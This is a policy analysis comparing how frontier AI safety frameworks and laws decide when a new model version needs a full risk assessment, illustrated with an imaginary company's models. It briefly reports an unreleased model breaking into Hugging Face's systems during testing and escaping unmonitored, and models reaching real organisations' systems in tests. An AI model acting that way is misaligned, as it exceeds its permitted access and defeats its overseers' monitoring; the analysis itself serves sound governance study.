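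SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but not a list of the changes. Zhu judged that companies didn't fully identify what had changed in 60% of the trigger and threshold changes for which they gave some explanation. Zhu coded the changes with a set of language models and no second human coder, and the models often disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial. The 60% figure is therefore rough, but the deleted triggers are clear from the framework texts.

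### The European life cycle

The European Commission's single-model approach goes further than Google's rule, because under the Commission's non-binding position, no amount of later training by the original developer creates a new model. The AI Act itself is less clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that one of the Act's recitals mentions developers modifying or fine-tuning models into new ones, but that the Act doesn't specify how much change this requires.

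A developer notifies the Commission only once for all versions built on the same base, but its duties last as long as the model does. If a coding agent built on an old base turns out to be far more dangerous than its predecessors, the developer can't rely on the tests the model passed a year ago. It has to update its assessment because the grounds for accepting the risk have changed. The Commission thus avoids most arguments about whether a version is "new", and the difficulty becomes deciding when the old grounds no longer hold.

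The same Act takes the opposite approach to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. If a provider substantially modifies one of these, the law treats the result as a new system. The provider must complete a new conformity assessment and wait for a new certificate (*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026). A change of operating system or intended purpose can count as a substantial modification. This rule suits a product with one stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare against, and its developer may change it every few weeks.

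### GPT-5.1 as an update

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 is an example of reporting by update. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking as the "next iteration" of its GPT-5 models and published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) instead of a complete system card. The release came seven weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI applies that law.

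Most of the addendum is new results on everyday safety, such as how often the models produced hateful or sexual content, let users get round their safeguards, or encouraged emotional dependence. The reasoning model did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hate and sexual content. The chat model beat the August version of GPT-5's chat model in every category, but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. An update can therefore look like an improvement or a decline depending on which earlier version the developer compares it with, which is why Google's fixed baseline is useful.

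OpenAI covered severe risks in three sentences. It referred readers to the original GPT-5 card and kept the High rating for biological and chemical risk and its safeguards. It also reported, without giving scores, that tests of near-final checkpoints had found no plausible chance of a High rating for cyberattacks or AI self-improvement.

Carrying over a High rating is cautious, because the new version keeps the stronger safeguards whether or not it needs them. It is riskier to carry over a finding that a model is below a threshold, since more training could have made it false, and OpenAI ran new tests in those cases. Carrying over the High rating for biology leaves a gap, however, because the addendum offers no new evidence that GPT-5.1 was still below the Critical level.

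If SB 53 had applied and GPT-5.1 had counted as substantially modified, OpenAI would have had to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The three sentences in the addendum might pass as a summary of the assessments and their results, but the addendum contains nothing about outside evaluators.

### The imaginary company's releases

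Suppose the imaginary company releases chat model C first, then reasoning model R, then coding agent A. All three derive from base model B, so they count as one model under both Google's rule and the Commission's.

C gets a full assessment under Google's procedure. Its cyber score is 30, far below the company's threshold of 70, so the company concludes that C needs no special cyber safeguards. The lighter check on R shows that general ability has risen from 70 to 82. That is surely a material increase, so the company must consider whether its argument about C still holds. Suppose it gives R a full assessment to be careful, and R's cyber score is 55. If the company's alert threshold is 60, it does nothing further.

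Then the company trains A. The lighter check compares A with R, since R had the last full assessment. A has the same provenance, size and modality as R, and its general score is lower, at 76 compared with R's 82. All four kinds of evidence that Google lists for the lighter check therefore suggest that A is no more capable than R. But A's cyber score is 74, up from R's 55, which takes it past both the alert threshold and the main threshold at once. The company will discover this only if it runs a cyber test, which Google's text leaves optional, or if someone reasons that a model trained on programming is likely to be better at hacking.

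A less careful company might have done better here. If it had skipped the full assessment of R, it would be comparing A with C, and the general score would show a gain of six points. Even that small gain is more likely to prompt questions than a fall of six points.

The other rules give different results:

| Rule | R, released after C | A, released after R |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Same model; full assessment if the gain could undermine the case for C | Same model; full assessment only if the company notices the cyber gain |
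| SB 53 | New frontier model, so a report is due | Report due if the company considers the change substantial |
| EU rules | Same model; new assessment if the grounds for accepting its risks have failed | Same model; same test |
| xAI's framework | Yearly full assessment; smaller tests optional | Yearly full assessment; smaller tests optional |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Full assessment after six months of fine-tuning | Full assessment after six months of fine-tuning |

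California treats R differently because C falls below the compute threshold. The company had no frontier model before R, so R can't be a modified version of one and needs a report however the company defines "substantially modified". A could avoid one, depending on that definition. Neither release came near the fourfold increase in raw compute set out in Anthropic's old rule, but that rule's six-month limit would eventually have required a new assessment of the line, even if nobody had suspected that A was dangerous.

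### Whether fewer full assessments are worth the risk

The main reason to treat most releases as updates is the effort a full assessment takes. It can involve human experts probing the model for weaknesses and outside evaluators running their own tests. A developer saves many checkpoints and may release several versions a year, most of which hardly differ in any dangerous ability. If every version needed a full assessment, testers would have less time for the versions that mattered, and developers would have a reason to delay small fixes, including safety fixes.

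Post-training now does more than refine a base model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol High for cyberattacks in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical in November. If the two share a base model, a rule based on descent would treat them as versions of the same model. Such a rule could also group several products together. xAI's data disclosure gives "on or about September 2024" as the start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. A shared start date doesn't prove a shared training run, but if there was one, the rule could count a flagship, its successor, a coding model and a fast model as a single model.

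It would be better to keep Google's definition and fixed baseline, and require short tests in each risk area for every version it releases, than to require a full assessment each time. Google already has automated benchmarks for this purpose, so the tests should add little work compared with a full assessment. In the imaginary company, even a rough cyber test would probably detect a rise of 19 points. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a similar 2025 proposal, which would treat a modified model as new when its behaviour has changed, whether the developer measures this directly or through a proxy.

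Short tests can still miss abilities. A coding agent may do badly on written questions about hacking but well when it has a terminal and several hours, and OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in a single round of testing as a lower bound. A time limit like Anthropic's old six-month rule would help because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a warning sign first. xAI's yearly assessment doesn't either, but a year is a long time when a product line can move from High to Critical in two months.

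## Comparing a release with models already assessed

Several developers' rules call for a fuller assessment only if a new model is more capable than a baseline, such as the developer's earlier models. These rules work well when the new model is better at everything, but they are harder to apply to specialised product lines, where a new model may be better at hacking and worse at biology than the one before it.

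### Ranking models with several scores

Suppose a model's capability is a list of scores, one for each domain. One model outranks another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. Some pairs can't be ranked, because each model scores higher than the other in some domain. Mathematicians call such a ranking a *partial order*.

In the imaginary company, reasoning model R outranks chat model C, leading by 12 points each in general ability and biology and by 25 each in cyber and autonomy. R also outranks small model S. But neither R nor coding agent A outranks the other, because R leads by 6 points in general ability and 14 in biology, while A leads by 19 in cyber and 20 in autonomy. A doesn't outrank C either, because C scores 60 in biology and A scores 58.

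The company's "most capable" product could therefore be R or A. To identify one model, a rule that uses this phrase has to name a domain or combine the scores into an index.

An index always ranks the models, but the ranking depends on the weights. A plain average of the four scores puts A first, with 68.25 to R's 63.5. If biology counts for half and the other three scores for a sixth each, R leads by 66.3 to 64.8. Any index that gives every score a positive weight puts R above C and S, but whoever sets the weights decides whether R or A ranks as more capable.

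The problem grows with the number of domains. If scores in different domains were unrelated, one of two models would outscore the other in every domain only one time in eight with four domains (2 × (1/2)^4), and one time in 512 with ten. In practice, scores tend to rise together, and a newer, larger model often beats its predecessors in every domain, as Internal model I does here.

Suppose the company tests only its most capable product for dangerous abilities, and picks the one with the highest general score. It tests R, gets a cyber score of 55, and concludes that all its products are safely below the threshold of 70. That is true of C and S, which R outranks, but A scores 74. If the company ranked its products by the plain average instead, it would test A and find the cyber problem, but it would underestimate how capable its products are in biology, where A scores 58 and R scores 72.

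Testing the leader in each domain avoids both mistakes. The company would test R for biology and A for cyber and autonomy. If the leader in a domain is below the threshold, so is every other product. If the leader is above it, the company has to test the others too, or give them the same safeguards. However, the company still needs at least a rough score for every product in every domain to know which model leads.

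### Anthropic's old trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once avoided the ranking problem by measuring what went into a model. The first version, from September 2023, required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute and set a three-month limit between assessments. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger and extended the time limit to six months of post-training gains.

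Anthropic (2026) explains on the policy's update page that its last evaluations under the old three-month schedule finished three days late, and that the delay improved them. That schedule had also pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

Effective compute multiplies growth in training compute by growth in the efficiency of training methods, so if both triple, it rises ninefold. It is a single number, so it can rank any two models, but the ranking may have little to do with a particular danger. A used only about 5% more compute than R. Even internal model I, on its new and larger base, used only 2.7 times as much as R, so its methods would have had to be about 1.5 times as efficient as R's to reach the fourfold trigger.

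An assessment under the old policy could also stop a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks at an acceptable level. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated the plans it will carry out alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if competitors don't. An assessment now leads mainly to a published argument about risk.

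Between the two systems, Anthropic briefly used a named model as the standard. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and it didn't want to rely only on subjective judgements. In February 2026, it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded the model was below the threshold.

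A named model is a useful baseline because it stays the same while later models improve. But "clearly exceeding" doesn't specify a domain, so the promise would have been hard to apply to a specialised model like A.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy's web page, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 December, still lists it as the newest version.

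Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, along with some internal models. Anthropic must provide evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk, though it can analyse similar models together. If the imaginary company followed this policy, C, R, A and S would all be in the next report, however they compared with one another.

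The weakness is that a model could be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. If a company releases a model the day after a coverage date, the current report may come out 30 days later without it, and the next may take another six months. A model that the company releases and withdraws between two coverage dates would be in neither report.

A report that covers every model can still cover some in less depth than others. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter of more than sixty pages on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The section on "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" takes up about one of those pages. That may be enough if the other models are weaker in every relevant way, but a reader would need their scores to judge.

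Anthropic promises an extra analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than "all models" whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The earlier analysis must concern chemical or biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, or automated research. Anthropic refined this part of the policy in version 3.3 (May 2026).

Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" and decides for itself when a difference is large enough. The baseline also moves, because system cards come out with new models and an analysis in a system card counts as an earlier public analysis. A series of small improvements could therefore avoid triggering the rule. Google's fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's periodic reports limit the problem, since a new one is due within months.

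Because the policy says "all", a release triggers an extra analysis only if it is more capable than the strongest model already analysed. If being more capable than just one analysed model were enough, almost every release would need an analysis, since A and even C are more capable than S. The comparison also includes internal models that Anthropic has publicly analysed, so a public release weaker than one of those won't trigger an extra analysis, even if it is the strongest model customers have ever had.

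But a list of models may have no single strongest member. Suppose the imaginary company has analysed C and R and now releases A. There are at least three ways to read the rule:

- If "more capable" refers to general ability, A doesn't trigger an analysis, because it scores 76 and R scores 82.
- If A has to outrank every earlier model, it doesn't trigger an analysis either, because it outranks neither R nor C.
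- If a large lead in a relevant domain is enough, A does trigger one, because its autonomy score is 20 points above R's and autonomy bears on both misalignment and automated research.

The third reading best fits the rule's purpose, but the wording favours the first. The three risk areas specify which earlier models to include in the comparison, but not which abilities to compare.

Cyber isn't one of the three areas, and the policy's table of capability thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. The table has two rows for chemical and biological weapons and one each for misalignment and automated research. A model that improved only at hacking could therefore go without an extra analysis even on the third reading, and a Risk Report wouldn't have to treat cyberattacks as a separate threat.

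Anthropic may add other threats to a report, and it uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy. The omission still looks odd in 2026, because OpenAI has rated several models Critical for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also mentions that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models got into real organisations' systems during tests.

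### OpenAI's testing scope

OpenAI compares a release with its capability thresholds instead of with a list of models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching ..." and whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes how a deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguards would prevent that harm, how well they work and how much risk remains.

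OpenAI's framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and a plausible chance of reaching any one of them is enough to bring a model into scope. The framework also applies to deployments, so a model can come back into scope when OpenAI offers it in a new way.

Once a release is in scope, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. It collects the results in a Capabilities Report, which it sends to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group may conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it may ask for a "deep dive", such as work with human experts or a laboratory study.

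These rules would work for A if the company foresaw the danger. R's cyber score of 55 is 15 points below the threshold, the company has no Safeguards Report for cyber, and it is about to train R further on programming. A reasonable person would see a plausible chance that the resulting model would cross the threshold. The automated tests would then reveal A's cyber score of 74, whatever its general score was. But the company has to make that forecast before it has the test results. If it thinks of A as R with better programming skills, it may never run the cyber test.

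The second half of the rule saves work after a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the company writes a Safeguards Report for A and later releases another coding agent with a cyber score of 75. The existing report may already address the risks at that level, so the general rule doesn't cover the new agent unless the agent could reach a higher threshold or a threshold in another domain. This is sensible if the new agent gets A's safeguards and they work equally well on it.

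OpenAI gives four examples of deployments in scope:

| OpenAI's example | How it applies to the imaginary company |
|---|---|
| Every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3 | R is the obvious case; C, A and S depend on the meaning of "frontier" |
| Any agentic system that substantially raises the capability frontier, including significant internal agents | A, if the frontier includes cyber and autonomy |
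| A significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes the old reports inapplicable | Letting customers fine-tune R |
| An incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability | S, if its abilities surprise the company |

The first example is broader than the general rule because it covers every frontier model the company releases, even if an existing Safeguards Report deals with all the thresholds the model might reach. But OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model". The two models it gives as examples, o1 and o3, were both large reasoning models, so it's unclear whether a strong chat model or a cheap reasoning model counts. The question arose at once, because OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 the day before without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The Safety Advisory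 Group decides unclear cases.

The last example has a different problem. An unexpected gain brings an update into scope, but the company has to test the update to discover the gain. The word "unexpectedly" also seems misplaced. If the company trains A to be better at finding software flaws and succeeds, the gain is expected, so this example leaves A out. The general rule or the second example can still cover A, so the word probably does little harm there, but a plain reference to significant gains would be clearer.

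A footnote adds that models made by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing a model below a High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. (Quantizing means storing the weights with less precision so that the model takes less memory and computation to run.) The footnote makes sense for quantizing, which seldom improves a model. It is riskier for fine-tuning, because the company could make A by fine-tuning R, which is below the cyber threshold.

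OpenAI promises to publish information about its test results for "major deployments", another term it does not define. The term may cover fewer releases than OpenAI's commitment to test does, so OpenAI could be committed to testing an update without having promised to publish the results.

### The 2023 trigger and the coming rewrite

OpenAI (2023) introduced the first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 as a "living document". That version called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's rule set the compute threshold at a fourfold increase. Internal model I used 2.7 times as much compute as R, so it would have met OpenAI's compute trigger on raw compute alone. R used 1.3 times as much compute as C, so it would not have met the trigger on that basis.

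The 2025 version no longer relies on doublings of compute. In it, OpenAI justified using more automated tests on the grounds that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often. The advances in reasoning also make compute a worse trigger, because a modest amount of reinforcement learning can now produce a large jump in capability.

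The 2025 rule is harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know what OpenAI's staff considered plausible before the tests.

The framework is now due for replacement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. This is an example of a trigger that works by domain, because a result in cyber alone was enough for OpenAI to pause some work on Astra and strengthen its security.

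Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributes its new safety work to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. It still used the existing thresholds when it released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

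OpenAI applies its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which isn't the replacement, to covered models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally.

The August announcement included one new comparison rule. OpenAI now requires extra monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Automated classifiers check every word fragment the model processes and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needs of the monitored work, so it matters which models the rule covers.

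"Sol capability" presumably meant the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, the current Sol model in August. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, and it rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyberattacks. If the phrase refers to whichever Sol model is current, the rule now covers fewer models than it did in August, but if it refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule covers more models with every generation. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the fixed standard is safer, and OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by adding the version number.

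The rule also needs to specify the domain in which it compares capability. In the imaginary company, a rule for models "at R capability and above" would miss A if "capability" meant general ability. Cyber and autonomy capabilities are more relevant to monitoring against break-ins, and A is well above R in both.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that even the people who know a model best can misjudge its capabilities. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't running this monitoring on the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring decision was separate from the scope of testing, and the break-in happened during a test. But OpenAI's "plausible chance" rule depends on the same kind of judgement.

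### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's February 2025 framework set out a two-stage test. The company would first benchmark its most advanced models on general abilities that it regarded as precursors of dangerous ones. These abilities included reasoning, software engineering, and autonomous planning and tool use. Microsoft would then assess models with frontier-level results in more depth for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. It would repeat the first stage at least every six months to detect gains from post-training.

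The first stage would probably catch A if Microsoft looked at each benchmark separately, since A should do very well on software engineering and autonomy. If Microsoft averaged the scores, A's weaker results elsewhere could hide the gain. The first stage also applies only if A counts as one of the "most advanced models".

Amazon's framework, from the same month, called for tests during training and before the release of new frontier models. Amazon would also retest a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance its underlying capabilities. This retesting rule suits a specialised line better than Anthropic's "all" because the updated model doesn't have to outperform every other Amazon model, but someone still has to foresee that an update could bring a meaningful gain.

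Meta's March 2025 text, since replaced, covered only models that exceeded the industry's most advanced ones. A developer that stayed slightly behind its strongest competitor in general ability could have released one model after another without any of them being covered, even if one led the industry in cyber capabilities. The comparison also leaves out safeguards. A competitor's more capable model may reliably refuse dangerous requests that the new model sometimes answers.

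xAI's yearly assessment doesn't depend on comparing models. A's cyber score could go unnoticed for most of a year, but at least no one has to decide whether A is more capable than R.

### Comparing by domain

Most of these rules either compare models' overall capability or don't specify a measure. The table applies them to A, assuming the company has already released and assessed R.

| Rule | Standard for comparison | Measure | Is A covered? |
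|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, extra analysis | All models already publicly analysed | Not stated; probably overall capability | Probably not |
| OpenAI, 2025 testing scope | Capability thresholds and existing Safeguards Reports | By domain | Yes, if the company foresees the cyber gain |
| OpenAI, 2026 monitoring rule | Sol | Not stated | Unclear |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Frontier-level results on precursor benchmarks | Several general abilities | Probably, if A counts as one of the most advanced models |
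| Amazon, 2025 | The model before the update | Not stated | Yes, if the company foresees a meaningful gain |
| Meta, March 2025 | The industry's most advanced models | Probably overall capability | Only if A exceeds them |

OpenAI's 2025 scope is the best of these for a company with several product lines because it ties the decision to particular dangers, but it relies on a forecast. Anthropic's periodic report covers every public model without requiring one, but it can come months after the release and doesn't have to assess cyber risk.

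A better trigger would compare each release with the best model already assessed in each domain. The company has assessed R, which scored 72 in biology, 55 in cyber and 45 in autonomy. A is far above R in cyber and autonomy, so it would need a full assessment in both. It is 14 points below R in biology, so the company could skip the biology assessment. C and S wouldn't need a full assessment in any domain. This takes less work than fully assessing every product and still finds the crossing.

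OpenAI's decision to skip some of the biology tests on GPT-6 Luna rested on a comparison like this within a single domain.

The company should use the comparison only to decide which tests to run, and the threshold to decide whether a model needs safeguards. Suppose it later releases a model with a cyber score of 72. That model is weaker than A, so it might not need a new cyber assessment, but it is above the threshold of 70 and needs the same safeguards. A rule that applied only to models more capable than A would exempt it from those safeguards.

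Domain scores have errors too, and a fair comparison needs equally thorough tests of both models. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A developer that tests the older model badly will overestimate the new one's advance and do extra work, while one that tests the new model badly may miss a dangerous gain. Differences as small as the two points by which A trails C in biology are probably not worth acting on in either direction.

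### Flexible wording

Developers have reasonable arguments for avoiding fixed triggers. Anthropic found that specific testing requirements could go out of date as research advanced, and concluded after the policy's first year that it needed more flexibility. It also thinks evaluation science is too immature to predict how much margin a model needs below a threshold. OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, partly because the tests may be flawed. Under a fixed numerical trigger, a company could have to spend weeks on a harmless update while a more dangerous model waited.

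The three-day delay breached the old rule even though it produced better tests, and a company that publicly admits to such breaches has an incentive to write rules it can't break. Anthropic also accepts that looser rules have a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

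Critics worry that flexible wording leaves little to enforce. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog ailabwatch, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how much assurance its safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection applies at least as well to "plausible chance", which has no stated probability.

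In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI took a more favourable view of Anthropic's rewrite. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, and they valued the Risk Reports for their transparency. But they noted that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account, and feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

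The case for flexibility is stronger for the content of the tests, which changes quickly, than for the decision to test at all. A developer could still judge what counts as a significant gain while publishing, for each release, the models it used for comparison, the scores in each domain and its reason for not doing a full assessment. For A, this would take one line in a table, and readers would easily notice a cyber score of 74 beside R's 55.

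## Using one assessment for several sibling models

A full assessment takes weeks, and sibling models often share most of what it examines. Developers therefore want to test one model thoroughly and rely on the result for the others. The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rule on when they can do this, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are much shorter.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

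Anthropic sells a large model called Opus, a mid-priced one called Sonnet and a small one called Haiku. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the AI risk management advisory organisation SaferAI, imagined a developer that trains all three at once. If the developer can show Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do on the two smaller models.

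The rule he was describing is in the second appendix of the Code's safety chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, call the thoroughly assessed model a "safe reference model". A model can be the reference for a particular risk under these conditions:

- The developer has put it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which documents the model's risks and safeguards. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 doesn't need any of this.
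- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer can then treat a sibling as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the sibling could cause the harm.
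- The sibling scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark. The developer may disregard negligible errors and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

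This comparison is better than most in company frameworks because it covers each risk separately and includes safeguards. Every developer has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

The exception for older models is a weak point. A small model released in 2026 might score no higher than a flagship from early 2025, so its developer could rely on a reference model that never went through the Code's process.

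### What the developer no longer has to do

| Duty under the Code | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Falls away for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Falls away for that risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Falls away if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Falls away |
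| Identifying risks and testing the model internally | Remains |
| Safeguards, security and incident reporting | Remain |
| Model Report to the AI Office | Remains, and must justify the comparison |

Campos's summary is more lenient than this list. The Code doesn't expressly excuse Sonnet or Haiku from internal tests. But developers don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and they can write one Model Report for several models if the work on one makes no sense without the others. A developer could probably avoid a lot of internal work this way, but it would have to justify doing so each time.

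The Code's explicit exemptions for sibling models mostly reduce outside scrutiny. They remove the requirement for outside evaluators, who would be well placed to check whether a sibling is as safe as the reference model. The Code also waives the public summary for "a similarly safe or safer model", so the public may see nothing about the model, although the AI Office still receives the developer's justification. The Code doesn't specify whether the model must qualify for every risk, but waiving the summary for one that qualified only in biology and was dangerous in cyber would make little sense.

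A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped on the siblings. This period applies only to the skipped work. If the new evidence undermines the case that a sibling is safe, the developer must update that sibling's report within a reasonable time, and it can't keep selling a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

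The Code is less clear on whether a similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one. Suppose outsiders test one model, and the developer then releases five more, each scoring two points above the last, and treats each gain as minor. The fifth scores ten points above the model that outsiders tested. A reference must have completed the "full" assessment, and the Code describes similarly safe models as having parts of that assessment "exempted and/or reduced". A model with exemptions therefore probably can't be a reference, but a sentence ruling it out would help.

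The Code has a separate exemption from its security measures. A developer doesn't have to apply them to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption could apply to a small model like S even when its developer has no suitable reference model of its own.

### Applying the rule to the imaginary company

Suppose the imaginary company has fully assessed reasoning model R and wants to rely on the result for its other products. The table assumes that each product is a separate model with safeguards at least as strong as R's.

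| Risk | R | C, chat | S, small | A, coding agent | R can be the reference for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 72 | 60 | 50 | 58 | C, S and A |
| Cyber | 55 | 30 | 28 | 74 | C and S |
| Loss of control (autonomy score) | 45 | 20 | 18 | 65 | C and S |
| Manipulation | No score | No score | No score | No score | None until the company tests for it |

R's assessment can't fully replace an assessment of A. A needs its own outside evaluation for cyber and loss-of-control risks, but the company could use R's assessment for biology if the extra programming training hasn't weakened A's refusals.

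The result for C depends heavily on the assumption about safeguards. Suppose R's safeguards let through 1% of dangerous biology requests and C's let through 10%. C's help is less useful than R's, but C gives it ten times as often, so the company could no longer call C similarly safe. The obvious remedy is putting R's filters on C.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem. If customers may fine-tune C but not R, they could train away C's refusals or make it better at biology, and R's assessment would contain no evidence about the result. The Code lists vulnerability to the removal of safeguards as a source of risk. The company would have to test fine-tuned versions of C, or include fine-tuning in its assessment of R. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly adapts tests to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

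S has its own weights, so it doesn't automatically have the refusals that the company trained into R. It may have learned some by imitating R's answers, but the company has to check.

For manipulation, the risk ranking of the two products could reverse. The Code counts the number of users as a source of risk, and a cheap chat model usually has far more users than a reasoning model. C might therefore be riskier than R even if it were slightly less persuasive.

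Under the European Commission's single-model approach, C, R and A count as one model. The company would describe all three in one Model Report, including how their risks and safeguards differ. It would have to give outside evaluators the most capable version for each risk: R for biology, and A for cyber and loss of control. The result for A is much the same. The company would most need the similarly safe rule for S, provided S passes the EU's compute threshold.

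### Six-monthly updates in the Code and at OpenAI

The Code requires developers to update a Model Report whenever something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as more post-training, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. Under Measure 7.6, developers must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. Each of these updates involves another full assessment, although developers can reuse the parts that still hold, so the exceptions save them work.

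OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It contains the same three exceptions as the Code, but in looser wording:

| | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Duty every six months | Provide an updated report | Determine whether to update the report |
| Unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
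| Successor on the way | The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |
| Similarly safe model | Must qualify for each identified risk | No mention of each risk |

(Propensities are a model's behavioural tendencies, and affordances are what it has access to, such as tools.)

If OpenAI gives an existing model a new tool without changing its underlying abilities, OpenAI's exception could apply, but the Code's exception for an unchanged model would not, because the model's affordances have changed. OpenAI's separate promise to update a report when a model becomes materially riskier should cover the most serious changes. But it doesn't mention near misses or incidents involving a similar model, both of which the Code lists as possible grounds for an update.

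If a successor expected in three weeks arrives three months late, a developer following the Code has missed a required update, while OpenAI has still met its own commitment as long as the plan was genuine.

The missing words about each risk matter because of manipulation, which OpenAI is still at an early stage of learning to assess. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing the model beforehand. But the Code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update only if it shows that a model is similarly safe for every risk, and that comparison depends on benchmark scores. OpenAI would struggle to show this without suitable benchmarks for manipulation.

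None of this changes OpenAI's obligations under the Code, which it has signed. OpenAI also describes the framework as a public summary, so the version it gives the AI Office may be closer to the Code's wording. But outsiders can check the company only against the public summary.

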